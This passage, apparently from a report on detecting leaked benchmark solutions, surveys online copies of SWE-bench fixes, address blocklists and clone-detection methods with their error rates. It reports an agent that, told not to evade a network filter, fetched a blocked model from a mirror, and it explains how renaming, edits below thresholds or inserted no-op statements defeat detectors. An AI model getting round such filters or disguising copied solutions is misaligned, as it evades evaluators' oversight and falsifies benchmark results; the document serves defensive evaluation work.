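The evaluator of a public benchmark needs a list of all the places where the fix can be found, which is much harder to produce. Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019), in *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, found a "combinatorial explosion" in the number of commits that contain the same file. A file that nobody edits is part of every later version of its project and of each fork. Rousseau and colleagues found a way to index all of these occurrences on ordinary hardware, but the scanner's option for tracing where a file came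 from is still experimental, and users need special permission for it.

A copy's absence from the archive isn't good evidence that no copy exists. Máj wrote in 2023 that Software Heritage updated its projects at irregular intervals that could last years, and that it hadn't revisited one of his own in two years. Searching GitHub directly wasn't practical either. Máj calculated that collecting basic information about every public project would have taken five years under the limits at the time.

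### AgentSeal's audit of SWE-bench Pro

*AgentSeal*, an undated Hugging Face forum post by the developers of an auditing tool of that name, reports a search for copies of the solutions to all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. For 234 of the tasks (32%), the tool found text from the reference solution in a repository other than the original.

The 234 cases may include forks, mirrors, vendored copies, course projects and other people's evaluation files, and the tool did not sort them. It also had no dates, so the developers warn against treating the 32% as a rate of contamination in training data. The missing dates matter less for run-time retrieval, because an agent can use any copy that is online on the day of the run.

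The text matching has weaknesses that matter more here. The post gives no error rate for it, and a short fix can turn up in an unrelated project by coincidence. It also presumably missed copies that somebody had substantially rewritten. The post also reports that 76 "source repositories" probably appear in a large collection of training code. That figure looks wrong, because the benchmark's public tasks come from only 11 repositories. It may be a count of tasks instead.

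Readers can check much of the main result because the audit provides GitHub links for 228 of the 234 cases. An evaluator who blocks GitHub would cut off all 228 of those copies, but the audit provides little evidence of how many exist on other sites. It is useful as a rough indication that copies of SWE-bench Pro's solutions are common, but it can't support a precise estimate of how many tasks are exposed.

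### Why lists of blocked addresses miss copies

Evaluators can't delete copies from other people's servers, so many block the addresses instead. A blocklist matches addresses by name, so it misses copies at unlisted addresses, which a search by content could find. For example, nobody would think to block the personal server that hosts a synchronised copy of Django.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied how well web addresses identify leaked answers when agents search the web to answer medical exam questions. Earlier researchers had looked for leaks by checking whether an agent's search results included pages on Hugging Face. Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider this too coarse, because answers also circulate on forums and exam-preparation sites, and a page about a benchmark doesn't necessarily contain its answers.

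Their own method begins with a longer list of suspicious addresses, but then examines the content of the pages that the agent opened. It measures the longest passage that a page shares with the question, and a judge model decides whether the page gives away the answer. The results on two of their benchmarks show how little an address reveals:

| Benchmark | Questions | Suspicious address in the search results | Answer found on an opened page |
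|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 1,556 | 507 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 994 | 23 |

On MedXpertQA, the agent found a leaked answer for only about 2% of the questions with a suspicious address. It did better on questions with suspicious addresses than on the others on four of the six benchmarks, and worse on the other two. But when it had found a leaked answer, it was usually right.

The table can't show how many leaks the list of addresses missed, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other sites may contain the questions. Copied exam questions are also easier to find than copied code, because somebody who reposts a question usually keeps its wording, while a fork can change the code around a fix and still contain the fix.

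Sometimes an agent looks for a mirror because the evaluator has blocked the original. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of items to label and routed their internet traffic through a filter. The filter blocked pages that hosted the correct labels or models trained on them, and the agents were told not to try to get around it. In one task, the agents had to recognise AI-generated text. An agent running GLM 5.3 Flash couldn't download a suitable detector from Hugging Face, so it got one from ModelScope, a Chinese site that hosts many of the same models. The detector's training data included part of the benchmark.

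This happened in only one of 60 runs, and the agent had taken a trained model rather than code, but the same could happen with any project that has a mirror. Agents may also be able to get around command filters. AuraForge blocks commands such as `git clone` and `pip download`, but an agent might be able to fetch the same files with a few lines of Python. A list of permitted addresses is safer because it blocks unknown mirrors by default, although a permitted package registry can still supply a later release. Sonthalia and colleagues kept their list of forbidden addresses, added the source they had missed, and repeated the run. They found that source only because they had recorded the agent's traffic and had a judge model review the records afterwards.

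## How do clone detectors recognise renamed or edited code?

After a run, an evaluator can compare the submission with a known copy of the solution. Comparing file hashes misses a copy if the agent has renamed even one variable, so clone detectors discard details that are easy to change and compare what is left. Discarding more detail makes a copy harder to disguise, but it also makes independently written programs look more alike.

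The table lists which versions of the interval function each method should match to the original, version A. Version B changes only the names, C also edits and reorders statements, and D uses a different algorithm.

| Method | B (renamed) | C (edited) | D (new algorithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token normalisation, then a test for equality | Yes | No | No |
| Shared tokens in any order, names kept | No | No | No |
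| Winnowing | Yes | Only with short runs | No |
| Greedy string tiling | Yes | Only with a low minimum | No |
| Syntax trees | Yes | In part | No |
| Dependence graphs | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Embeddings and language models | Probably | Probably | Possibly |

### Replacing names and values with placeholders

Most detectors begin by splitting the code into tokens. Token normalisation then replaces every name with one placeholder and every literal value with another, and drops comments and layout. With V standing for any name, a line of version A and the corresponding line of B become identical:

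```
A:  end = max(end, next_end)    ->    V = V ( V , V )
B:  hi = max(hi, b)             ->    V = V ( V , V )
```

The same happens on all the other lines, so A and B become identical sequences of 86 tokens, and a simple equality test finds the match.

Using one placeholder for all names hides which name goes where. The line `start = max(end, next_start)` would also become `V = V ( V , V )`, although it does something else. A stricter method accepts two passages only if a consistent renaming turns one into the other. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, report that early versions of the plagiarism detector Moss used a technique like this. They found that a single placeholder worked just as well if they required slightly longer matches.

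Replacing literals is riskier when the task is to fix a bug. The Django username fix changed only the text inside two string literals. After normalisation, the broken and fixed files are identical, so a detector that replaces literals can't detect whether a submission contains the fix.

Normalisation takes one pass through the code and very little computation. But the equality test fails as soon as somebody inserts, deletes or replaces a token. Version C creates its result list before it checks for empty input, so its function body differs from A's on the first line.

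The clone detector NiCad tolerates some edits by comparing code line by line. It first reformats the code in a standard way, splitting statements into parts so that a small change affects only one line (Roy and Cordy, *NICAD*). It then looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of lines that occurs in both programs in the same order, with gaps allowed (Cordy and Roy, *Tuning Research Tools for Scalability and Performance*).

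Version A has 14 lines without its comment. With all names replaced, the longest subsequence of lines it shares with C has six lines, or 43% of A. A common threshold for NiCad is 70%, so it would miss C. NiCad can easily skip an inserted line, but some lines in C have also been moved, and a subsequence must keep lines in the same order.

### Keeping the names and ignoring the order

SourcererCC makes the opposite choice. Sajnani, Saini and colleagues (2015), in *SourcererCC*, treat each function as a bag of tokens, which records how often each name, keyword and literal occurs but not where. Operators and punctuation don't count. Two functions X and Y are clones if

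shared tokens ≥ θ × max(|X|, |Y|)

where |X| is the number of tokens in X, and θ is a threshold that Sajnani and colleagues set to 0.7. Versions A, B and C happen to have 43 such tokens each, so a pair has to share at least 31.

| Pair | Shared tokens | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 15 | 35% |
| A and C | 12 | 28% |
| B and C | 40 | 93% |

The edits that turned B into C barely affect this method, because nearly all of the same words are still there. Renaming affects it much more. A and B are the same program, but they share only keywords, numbers and built-in functions such as `sorted`. An agent can therefore make a copied function hard to detect by renaming everything in it, but not by rearranging it and keeping the names.

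The method is fast because the program sorts each function's tokens from rarest to most common and indexes only the rarest. If two functions of 43 tokens share at least 31, at least one shared token must be among the 13 rarest in both, so indexing those 13 is enough. SourcererCC searched 250 million lines of Java for clones in four and a half days on an ordinary workstation.

### Winnowing

Moss uses normalised tokens but doesn't need two programs to match from start to finish. It hashes every run of k consecutive tokens and looks for hashes that occur in both. (Schleimer and colleagues describe the method in terms of characters, but it works the same way on tokens.)

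Because a program has almost as many such runs as it has tokens, storing every hash would take a lot of space, and a detector has to choose which to keep. Keeping every tenth hash fails, because one token inserted at the beginning shifts all the others, and the edited copy may then keep a completely different set. Keeping only hashes divisible by some number p avoids this problem but can leave long stretches of code with no fingerprint.

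Winnowing instead slides a window of w hashes across the sequence and keeps the smallest hash in each window. If several tie for smallest, it keeps the rightmost.

For a short example, it helps to use coarser tokens: one for each assignment, function call, `return` and `continue`, and one for the start and end of each block. Versions A, C and D then look like this, and B is the same as A:

```
A:  def{ if{ return }if assign call assign assign for{ if{
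    assign call else call assign }if }for call return }def

C:  def{ assign if{ call return }if assign call assign for{
    if{ call assign continue }if assign call }for return }def

D:  def{ assign for{ call call }for assign assign for{ call
    if{ assign if{ call }if else if{ assign }if assign }if
    }for return }def
```

The longest run that A and C share is `return }if assign call assign`, which has five tokens. With k = 3, it contains three overlapping runs. Suppose their hashes are 41, 18 and 72, and the runs around them have other hashes. With w = 3, this part of each program gives:

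| Version | Hashes in order | Smallest in each window | Fingerprints kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63, 41, 18, 72, 35, 90 | 18, 18, 18, 35 | 18, 35 |
| C | 56, 29, 41, 18, 72, 84 | 29, 18, 18, 18 | 29, 18 |

Both versions keep 18, so the detector finds the match. This was guaranteed because the window (41, 18, 72) occurs in both sequences, and the choice of which number to keep depends only on the numbers inside the window.

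A run of n tokens contains n − k + 1 overlapping runs of length k. If two programs share a run of w + k − 1 tokens, it contains (w + k − 1) − k + 1 = w of these shorter runs, exactly enough to fill a window. Both programs keep the same hash from this shared window, which proves the general guarantee. In the example, w + k − 1 = 5, so the shared run is just long enough.

A passage shorter than k tokens can match only if two different runs happen to have the same hash. A shared passage of k to w + k − 2 tokens may or may not be detected.

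Larger windows save space but weaken the guarantee. Two neighbouring windows of w hashes together cover w + 1 hashes. Moving from one window to the next adds a fingerprint only if the smallest of these hashes is the first, which has just left the window, or the last, which has just entered. For random hashes, the probability of this is 2/(w + 1), so this is also the share of hashes that winnowing keeps.

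Schleimer and colleagues tested the formula on 500,000 web pages with k = 50 and w = 100. Winnowing kept 1.99% of the hashes, compared with a predicted 1.98%. Keeping only the hashes divisible by 50 took up about as much space but left one stretch of 29,983 characters without a fingerprint.

The computation is cheap. If c₁ to cₖ are the numbers that stand for the tokens in a run, and b is a fixed number, the hash of the run is

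H = c₁bᵏ⁻¹ + c₂bᵏ⁻² + … + cₖ

and the hash of the next run is (H − c₁bᵏ⁻¹)b + cₖ₊₁. The program removes the oldest token and adds the newest without going through the rest again.

Winnowing ignores where in a program a match occurs, so moving a whole function has almost no effect. Inserting statements disrupts matching more, because each one splits a shared run in two. In ordinary tokens with names and numbers replaced, the longest run that versions A and C share is 21 tokens, from `start, end = ordered[0]` to the first name in the loop's comparison. The plagiarism detector Dolos uses a window of 17 by default, according to the blog post *Measuring code similarity*. With that window, winnowing is guaranteed to find a 21-token run only if k is 5 or less.

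A k that low would produce false positives elsewhere. Schleimer and colleagues found that each type of document has a value of k at which most matches come from copying, and that slightly smaller values produce many obvious false positives. They determined this informally, by looking at results for sample data.

### Greedy string tiling

JPlag, another plagiarism detector for programming courses, uses coarse tokens much like those in the example. In *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*, Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen (2002) chose tokens that describe a program's structure, which is harder to change than its wording. JPlag ignores names, literals, comments and the operators inside expressions, so it treats `a <= hi` and `a > hi` as the same.

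It then tries to cover one program with pieces of the other:

1. Find the longest run of unused tokens that occurs in both programs.
2. Mark these tokens as used in both. The run is now a "tile".
3. Repeat until no remaining run has at least M tokens, where M is the minimum match length.

The similarity of programs X and Y is

sim(X, Y) = 2 × (tokens covered by tiles) / (|X| + |Y|)

Versions A and C have 20 coarse tokens each, and the first tile is the five-token run from the winnowing example. If M is 3, that is the only tile, and the similarity is 2 × 5/40, or 25%. If M is 2, four more tiles of two tokens each raise the total to 13 tokens and the similarity to 65%. With JPlag's original default of M = 9, even the first tile is too short to count, so the similarity is 0%.

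| Minimum match length | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 25% | 27% |
| 2 | 100% | 65% | 45% |

With a minimum match length of 3 tokens, the new algorithm (D) scores slightly higher than the edited copy (C). D has 24 tokens, and two runs of three happen to occur in A as well. One of them, `assign assign for{`, represents setting up two variables before a loop. With a minimum of 2, C scores higher again, but nearly half of D also matches.

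Tiles don't have to be in the same order in both programs, so moving a method leaves the score unchanged as long as the method is longer than M. Michael Wise explains in *YAP3* that he developed the algorithm because students were shuffling independent pieces of code. In the worst case, the number of steps grows with the cube of the programs' length, but hashing makes it nearly proportional to the length in practice. In 2002, JPlag compared all pairs among 99 programs of about 250 lines each in six seconds.

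Prechelt and colleagues asked programmers to disguise copied programs from a detector. The programmers changed names 44 times, which never had any effect because renaming doesn't change the tokens. They changed control structures 35 times, for example by replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop, and every one of these changes broke a match in that part of the program. Few people made enough such changes to hide a whole program. An agent can make them much faster, and Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, point out that the effort of disguising a program used to protect these detectors, but automated tools have removed most of it.

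One countermeasure is to merge neighbouring matches. JPlag's documentation describes an option that joins matches of at least two tokens if no more than six tokens separate them. For A and C, this would join the five-token tile to the `for{ if{` that follows, making seven matching tokens. That is still below the minimum of 9, and the option couldn't join the remaining tiles because C swaps the two branches of the `if`, which puts those tiles in a different order.

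The similarity formula also penalises differences in length. If somebody pastes all 20 tokens of version A into a program with 160 tokens of its own, the similarity is only 2 × 20/200, or 20%. To check whether a submission contains a leaked function, an evaluator should instead divide the covered tokens by the length of that function, which gives 100% here.

### Comparing syntax trees

A token sequence doesn't directly record which statements belong inside which others. A parser recovers this information by turning the code into a syntax tree, in which each loop or condition is a node with its contents below it. These are the loops of versions A and C, with names replaced:

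```
A:  for                               C:  for
      if V <= V                             if V > V
        V = V(V, V)                           V.V((V, V))
      else                                    V, V = V, V
        V.V((V, V))                           continue
        V, V = V, V                         V = V(V, V)
```

A detector can hash every subtree and look for hashes that the two programs share. A node's hash covers everything below it, just as Git's hash of a folder covers all the files inside. A and B therefore match all the way to the top. In C, the hashes of the `if`, the loop and the function all differ from those in A, but the hashes of many individual statements are the same.

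Versions A and C each have nine simple statements (ones that contain no other statements). Seven of C's have a counterpart in A, but only three of D's ten do. Counting matching subtrees in any order therefore separates the edited copy from the new algorithm much better than tiling did. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the three statements that A and D share, `V = []`, `V.V((V, V))` and `return V`, occur in many unrelated programs. If the detector ignores such small subtrees, most of the match between A and C disappears too.

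*Syntax tree fingerprinting for source code similarity detection* notes that exact matching methods work well when somebody copies code for convenience and changes little, but become less effective when a plagiarist edits more extensively.

Dolos, a plagiarism detector described by Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues (2024) in *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos*, parses each file into a syntax tree, masks names, strings and comments, writes the tree out as a sequence of tokens, and then applies winnowing. Its advantage is that parsers of the kind it uses exist for more than 130 programming languages. As with any form of winnowing, scattered edits weaken the comparison by breaking up the runs of tokens that two files share.

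Tree comparison needs a parser for each language, and it can be slow on large collections. In Sajnani and colleagues' tests, the tree-based detector Deckard took 72 minutes to process a million lines, compared with 90 seconds for SourcererCC. A patch by itself often doesn't parse, because it may begin in the middle of a block, so the evaluator has to apply it first and parse the resulting file. Edits that change the nesting, such as C's replacement of an `else` with a `continue`, are the first to break a tree match.

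### Comparing dependence graphs

Versions A and C have different trees, but their loops do the same things under the same conditions. A dependence graph records this directly, using statements as nodes and two kinds of connection between them. A data dependence links a statement that sets a value to one that uses it. A control dependence links a condition to the statements that run only if the condition has a certain outcome.

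In version A, the line with `max` runs only if the next interval starts at or before the end of the current one. The lines that store the current interval and begin a new one run only if the next interval starts later. Version C reverses the condition and replaces the `else` with a `continue`, but the same lines still run in the same cases. The graphs of the two loops therefore match, provided that the detector treats "`a <= hi` is true" and "`a > hi` is false" as the same condition.

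Outside the loop, C creates its list before the check for empty input and adds the last interval in the `return` statement. These differences affect only a few connections in the graph, so a detector that accepts partial matches should still catch C. D has a different graph altogether, because it carries a count from one step to the next and never compares two intervals.

Comparing whole graphs is slow because the detector has to match the nodes of one graph to those of the other. Recent plagiarism detectors avoid this by using the graph to standardise the code and then comparing tokens. Sağlam and Schmid describe a version for JPlag that removes statements with no effect on the result and puts independent statements in a standard order. If an agent adds unused variables or swaps two unrelated lines, the token sequence stays the same. JPlag's 2024 documentation lists this option only for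 Java and C++, so it did not help with Python benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

In *Same Same But Different*, Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2025) reverse specific kinds of rewriting. In their example, a short Java function prints square roots. A second version replaces the `for` loop with a `while` loop and moves an addition into the print statement. These changes break the shared token sequence into four pieces, all shorter than the minimum match length of 3, so the similarity is 0%.

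The program Nocte builds a graph of the code that combines its syntax tree with its data and control dependences. It then applies fourteen kinds of transformation that put different ways of writing the same thing into a standard form. For instance, it turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop and removes variables that the code uses only once. Both versions of the square-root function end up identical, so JPlag matches them completely.

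Nocte can reverse only the kinds of edits it has rules for, and its rules are for Java. To normalise version C, it would need rules that treat `len(spans) == 0` and `not spans` as equivalent for a list, and that treat appending an item and then returning the list as equivalent to returning the list with the item added. Dependence analysis is also harder in Python, where nothing in the code declares that `merged.append` changes `merged`. This method fails first on edits that change how data moves through the program, such as storing the intervals in a different data structure.

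### Embeddings and language models

With all of these methods, a person decides in advance what the detector should ignore. A learned detector works this out from examples. A neural network turns each piece of code into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers, and training on known clones pushes the embeddings of similar code closer together. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

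similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The evaluator still has to choose the threshold above which two pieces of code count as a match.

A neural network can also take a program's control and data flow as input. *From Bias To Improved Prompts* (2025) describes earlier work that did this and outperformed methods that compare syntax subtrees. Each piece of code needs only one pass through the network to compute its embedding, and comparing embeddings is very fast. An evaluator can embed a large collection once and search it repeatedly.

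A well-trained network should place A, B and C close together, and might place D near them too. But it has no list of edits it ignores and no equivalent of the winnowing guarantee, so nobody can predict which edit will make it miss a clone. It is most likely to fail on code unlike its training examples. According to *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025), detectors of this kind do well on clones with dissimilar code but perform worse on a different dataset.

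The alternative is to show both programs to a language model and ask whether they are clones. This requires no training, and the model can output reasons that a person can check. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* cites earlier results in which GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now old, beat traditional detectors at finding clones with dissimilar code.

A judge model should also give the same verdict each time it sees the same pair. The study found that temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, had little influence on consistency or accuracy. The wording of the prompt may matter more. *A systematic mapping study on the research landscape of LLM-based code clone* (2026) lists prompt sensitivity among the problems that still need research. Function names could also influence the verdict, since a model may recognise from the names `merge_intervals` and `join_spans`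 that two functions do the same job, without examining their code. *Impact of Identifier Names and Syntactic Similarity on LLM-Based Type-4 Clone Detection* (Inoue, 2026) examines this question.

A perfect detector of Type-4 clones would flag every submission that passes a good set of tests, including the honest ones, because they all do the same job as the reference solution. To detect leaks, an evaluator has to ask the model a narrower question, such as whether the two programs share choices that the task didn't require. For A and C, these might include unpacking the first interval before the loop and starting the loop at the second interval.

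Asking a language model takes the most computation per pair, but evaluators have fewer pairs to check than teachers do. In a class of 50 students, any student could have copied from any other, so a teacher has 1,225 pairs. An evaluator with one submission and one reference solution for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified has only 500. Having several altered copies of each solution increases that number, but methods too slow for searching millions of files can still be practical.

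### Why a minimum match length misses short fixes

Suppose the broken version of `merge_intervals` lacks three lines, and the reference solution adds them:

```python
        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
            start, end = next_start, next_end
```

If an agent copied this fix exactly, most detectors would discard the match because it is too short. The fix has three coarse tokens, `else call assign`, while JPlag's original minimum is 9. It has 19 ordinary tokens, still below the usual minimum of 30 or more.

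The minimum run length exists because unrelated programs can share short runs by chance. The example's 11 kinds of coarse token can form at most 11³ = 1,331 runs of three, and a few of those are extremely common. There are over two billion possible runs of nine. A high minimum works for a long copied file, because the file contains many long runs and a detector needs to find only some of them. A three-line fix has only one short run, so a minimum high enough to exclude coincidences also excludes the fix.

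Whole files are long enough to meet a clone detector's minimum size, but the broken file is already a near-duplicate of the fixed one, so even a submission that changed nothing would score close to 100% similarity.

Teachers have a similar problem when they hand out starter code, and both Moss and JPlag can exclude code that everybody received. Here, that would mean excluding the broken file, which leaves only the 19 tokens of the fix, still too few to meet the detector's minimum match length. Including a few unchanged lines on either side would make the match long enough, but those lines are the same in every submission, so they aren't evidence of copying.

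Lowering the minimum allows the detector to match the copied fix, but also code that is similar by coincidence. With a minimum of three coarse tokens, version D already scored higher than C. Any other submission that adds an `else` containing a call and an assignment would match this fix completely, even if it called a different function and assigned a different value.

For short fixes, an evaluator does better to keep the details that normalisation removes. An error message, an unusual variable name or a misspelling in a comment that appears in both the submission and the reference solution is stronger evidence of copying than three matching structural tokens. This evidence is also the easiest for an agent to remove, by renaming the variable and rewriting the comment.

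## How often are clone detectors wrong on renamed and lightly edited code?

The best clone detectors find nearly all copies that have only one or two small changes. They miss far more when about a third of the lines differ. There is much less evidence on how often they flag code that nobody copied.

### How researchers know which pairs are clones

The Mutation and Injection Framework creates known clones by copying a real function, making one small edit to the copy, and inserting both versions into a larger program. Svajlenko and Roy, in *Evaluating Clone Detection Tools with BigCloneBench*, used 15 kinds of edit that programmers commonly make to pasted code. Six change only layout or comments, four change a name or a literal value, and five add, delete or alter part or all of a line. From 250 Java functions of 15 to 200 lines, they generated 37,500 test programs, each with one known clone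 pair. *Smelling out Code Clones* (2015) cautions that artificial clones may not resemble the ones programmers create.

The alternative is to collect clones from real software. In *Comparison and Evaluation of Clone Detection Tools*, Bellon, Koschke and colleagues ran six detectors on eight C and Java programs, and one of the researchers judged a sample of the pairs the detectors reported. A benchmark made this way can't include a clone that all six detectors missed, so finding one doesn't raise a newer detector's score.

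BigCloneBench avoids this problem because its creators built it without clone detectors. They chose 43 common jobs, such as copying a file, and searched 25,000 open-source Java projects for functions that might do them. Human judges then marked the functions that did. Any two functions marked for the same job count as a clone pair, which gives more than eight million pairs.

BigCloneBench sorts Type 3 and Type 4 pairs by similarity rather than drawing a line between the two types. Similarity is the share of lines or tokens that two functions have in common after normalisation.

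### Recall and precision by clone type

The table shows results for Java, in per cent. The recall figures for artificial clones come from the mutation framework, and all the others come from BigCloneBench, using functions of at least 6 lines and 50 tokens. In BigCloneBench, a detector gets credit for a pair if the code it reports covers at least 70% of the lines of both functions.

| Detector | Main setting | Artificial clones, types 1 / 2 / 3 | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3, 90–100% similar | 70–90% similar | 50–70% similar | Precision |
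|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NiCad | 70% of lines | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 93 | 0.8 | 99 |
| SourcererCC | 70% of tokens | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 | 97 | 93 | 60 | 5 | 97.8 |
| Oreo | 55% of actions | not tested | 100 | 99 | 100 | 89 | 30 | 89.5 |
| iClones | at least 50 tokens | 100 / 92 / 96 | 100 | 82 | 82 | 24 | 0 | not tested |
| CCFinderX | at least 50 tokens | 99 / 70 / 0 | 100 | 93 | 62 | 15 | 1 | not tested |
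| Deckard | 85% similarity | 39 / 39 / 37 | 60 | 58 | 62 | 31 | 12 | 34.8 |

The artificial-clone results and the recall of the last three detectors are from Sajnani and colleagues, who set the minimum clone size for iClones and Deckard at 100 tokens in the artificial test. The other results are from *Oreo* (2018), which introduced a learned detector of that name. Oreo first selects functions that perform similar actions, such as calling the same functions, then uses a neural network to compare measurements of their code. iClones and CCFinderX compare sequences of tokens, and Deckard compares syntax trees. Deckard probably did poorly on artificial clones because its outdated parser can't read newer Java.

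NiCad misses most clones just below its 70% similarity threshold. Svajlenko and Roy divided the Type-3 clones into narrower similarity bands and found that NiCad caught 99% of pairs that were 75–80% similar, 85% of those that were 70–75% similar, and only 10% of those that were 65–70% similar. Copied code can therefore escape detection if an agent edits it to just below the threshold, whether or not the agent knows where the threshold is.

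SourcererCC keeps names and found only a 35% overlap between versions A and B of the interval function, yet it got a perfect score on artificial Type-2 clones because each has only one changed name or value. Version B has a new name for almost everything but is also a Type-2 clone, so high recall for this type doesn't mean that a detector can cope with thorough renaming. SourcererCC also did much worse on clones from different projects, finding only 48% of pairs that were 70–90% similar, compared with 86% within one project. Sajnani and colleagues suspect that this is because names differ more between projects.

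CCFinderX found none of the artificial Type-3 clones but 62% of the most similar real ones in BigCloneBench. The artificial test requires a detector to include the edited line in its match. BigCloneBench also accepts an unedited stretch if it covers 70% of the function, and CCFinderX often finds one. BigCloneBench's rule is more useful for detecting leaks, because an evaluator only needs to know that most of a function matches.

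The precision figures come from people checking a sample of the pairs each detector reported. For *Oreo*, two of the paper's authors checked 400 pairs per detector without knowing which detector had reported them, and found a precision of 97.8% for SourcererCC. Sajnani and colleagues, who created SourcererCC, had three people check 390 pairs and found 91%. Precision also depends on a detector's settings. Deckard's is 34.8% here, but it was 93% in an earlier test with a stricter threshold.

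Detectors that find more of the heavily edited clones seem to be somewhat less precise. Oreo catches 30% of the pairs that are 50–70% similar, far more than NiCad or SourcererCC, but about one in ten of the pairs it reports is wrong. *LVMapper* (2019) reports a similar precision, about 88%, for another detector designed for heavily edited clones.

None of these studies gives a false positive rate, which would require knowing how many of the unreported pairs aren't clones. In a search across thousands of projects, the rate would be tiny anyway, because almost all pairs of functions are unrelated.

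### Mislabelled pairs in BigCloneBench

BigCloneBench's judges assessed individual functions, not pairs, and their instructions let them accept a function that did the required job along with unrelated work. Every accepted function was then automatically paired with every other one for the same job, which Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) identify as the main flaw in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*. For copying a file, the judges accepted 3,084 functions and the benchmark's creators had written six examples, which makes 3,090 × 3,089 / 2 = 4,772,505 pairs. One of these functions uploads a file to a server, yet it counts as a clone of thousands of functions that do something quite different overall.

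A mistake about one function also affects every pair that includes that function. Most functions (88%) had only one judge, and judges disagreed about 14.5% of those that had several. Of two functions that supposedly transpose a matrix, one calculates distances between points and the other generates a random graph.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul examined 406 BigCloneBench clone pairs that were less than 50% similar, as are about 95% of the benchmark's clone pairs. They accepted a pair only if both functions had the same main purpose, and estimated that 93.9% of the pairs in this similarity range were mislabelled. They initially disagreed about 42 of the pairs they examined. If all 42 were real clones, the estimate would fall to 84.4%. A looser definition of a clone would lower the estimate further.

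The results for types 1 to 3 are probably less affected. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul consider the Type-1 and Type-2 labels unproblematic because those functions are nearly identical. They didn't assess the Type-3 pairs above 50% similarity. The table leaves out pairs below 50% similarity, where a detector may well be right to report no clones.

BigCloneBench is also unsuitable for measuring precision directly. The released version has 8,584,153 clone pairs and only 279,032 pairs labelled as non-clones, so a program that calls every pair a clone would have a precision of 96.9% and a recall of 100%. Many papers combine the two in an F1 score:

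F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The program that calls everything a clone would have an F1 of 98.4%. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench and judged that the mislabelling could weaken the claims of 128. Most of those claims concern Type-4 clones.

### Learned detectors on unfamiliar data

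A learned detector can also pick up the peculiarities of its training set. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul cite an experiment in which a simple linear model did well on BigCloneBench just by matching names. *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT* (2022) found that the F1 score of CodeBERT, a neural network trained on code, dropped significantly on functions and tasks it hadn't seen, even though they also came from BigCloneBench.

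The drop can be much larger on a different dataset. *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (2026) trained the neural network UniXcoder on either BigCloneBench or CLCDSA, which pairs programs in different languages, and tested it on both:

| Training data | F1 on BigCloneBench | F1 on CLCDSA |
|---|---|---|
| BigCloneBench | 0.940 | 0.269 |
| CLCDSA | 0.259 | 0.924 |

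Part of this drop comes from the datasets' different definitions of a clone. Clones in CLCDSA are programs that solve the same problem, while clones in BigCloneBench may be functions that share only a minor step. Most of the test pairs have little text in common, so the experiment doesn't show that UniXcoder would miss a renamed copy from an unfamiliar project. But the drop is a good reason not to expect an F1 of 0.94 on a new benchmark without testing the detector there.

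### JPlag, Moss and Dolos on student code

Comparable error rates for plagiarism detectors are harder to find, because nobody can be certain which students in a real class copied. In *A comparison of plagiarism detection tools*, Hage, Rademaker and van Vugt (2010) therefore ran two experiments on five tools, including JPlag and Moss. They measured sensitivity on programs they had deliberately plagiarised, and used real student work to get an idea of precision.

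Sağlam and Schmid also made their own disguised copies of programs from several university courses and compared more than four million pairs with JPlag. They give no precision or recall because they consider judging a plagiarism detector by a fixed cut-off "fundamentally flawed". Scores vary so much between courses that researchers can choose a suitable cut-off only after seeing the results, when they can pick one that favours their own tool. Sağlam and Schmid instead measure how far apart the scores of copied and unrelated pairs are. For example, they check whether the top three quarters of the copied pairs all score higher than the bottom three quarters of the unrelated ones.

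Simple additions to copied code can defeat JPlag. Sağlam and Schmid describe an automated attack that repeatedly inserts statements that have no effect. It lowered the similarity that JPlag and Moss measured between a copy and its source to below the average for unrelated student programs. Because the attack only adds statements, the result is still a Type-3 clone. When JPlag removed such statements before comparing programs, the gap between the median scores of copied and unrelated pairs grew by up to 99.65 percentage points. Against automated restructuring, JPlag's defences widened this gap by at most 22 points.

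Researchers who use Moss have to decide which matches to count. In its tests with two programming classes, *PasteTrace* (2025) checked every match by hand and separated "major links" from "minor links". Minor links are those where the shared code would be similar in any solution. *Collaboration Versus Cheating* (2018) counted everything above a 30% cut-off as plagiarism, and based the cut-off on cases the researchers had already reviewed. They accepted that this might include a few false positives but considered them unlikely because the programs were long.

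Maertens and colleagues report that an early version of Dolos was about as accurate as the leading tools. This comparison helps an evaluator choose between detectors, but it doesn't measure how many innocent submissions any of them would flag.

### Why independent code matches

Sajnani and colleagues examined SourcererCC's false positives and found code that was similar but that nobody would call a clone. Some functions used the same programming interface (a set of functions that a library offers to other programs), which often requires the same calls in the same order. Others were unit tests (code that checks small pieces of a program) that tested different behaviour but consisted of much the same series of checks.

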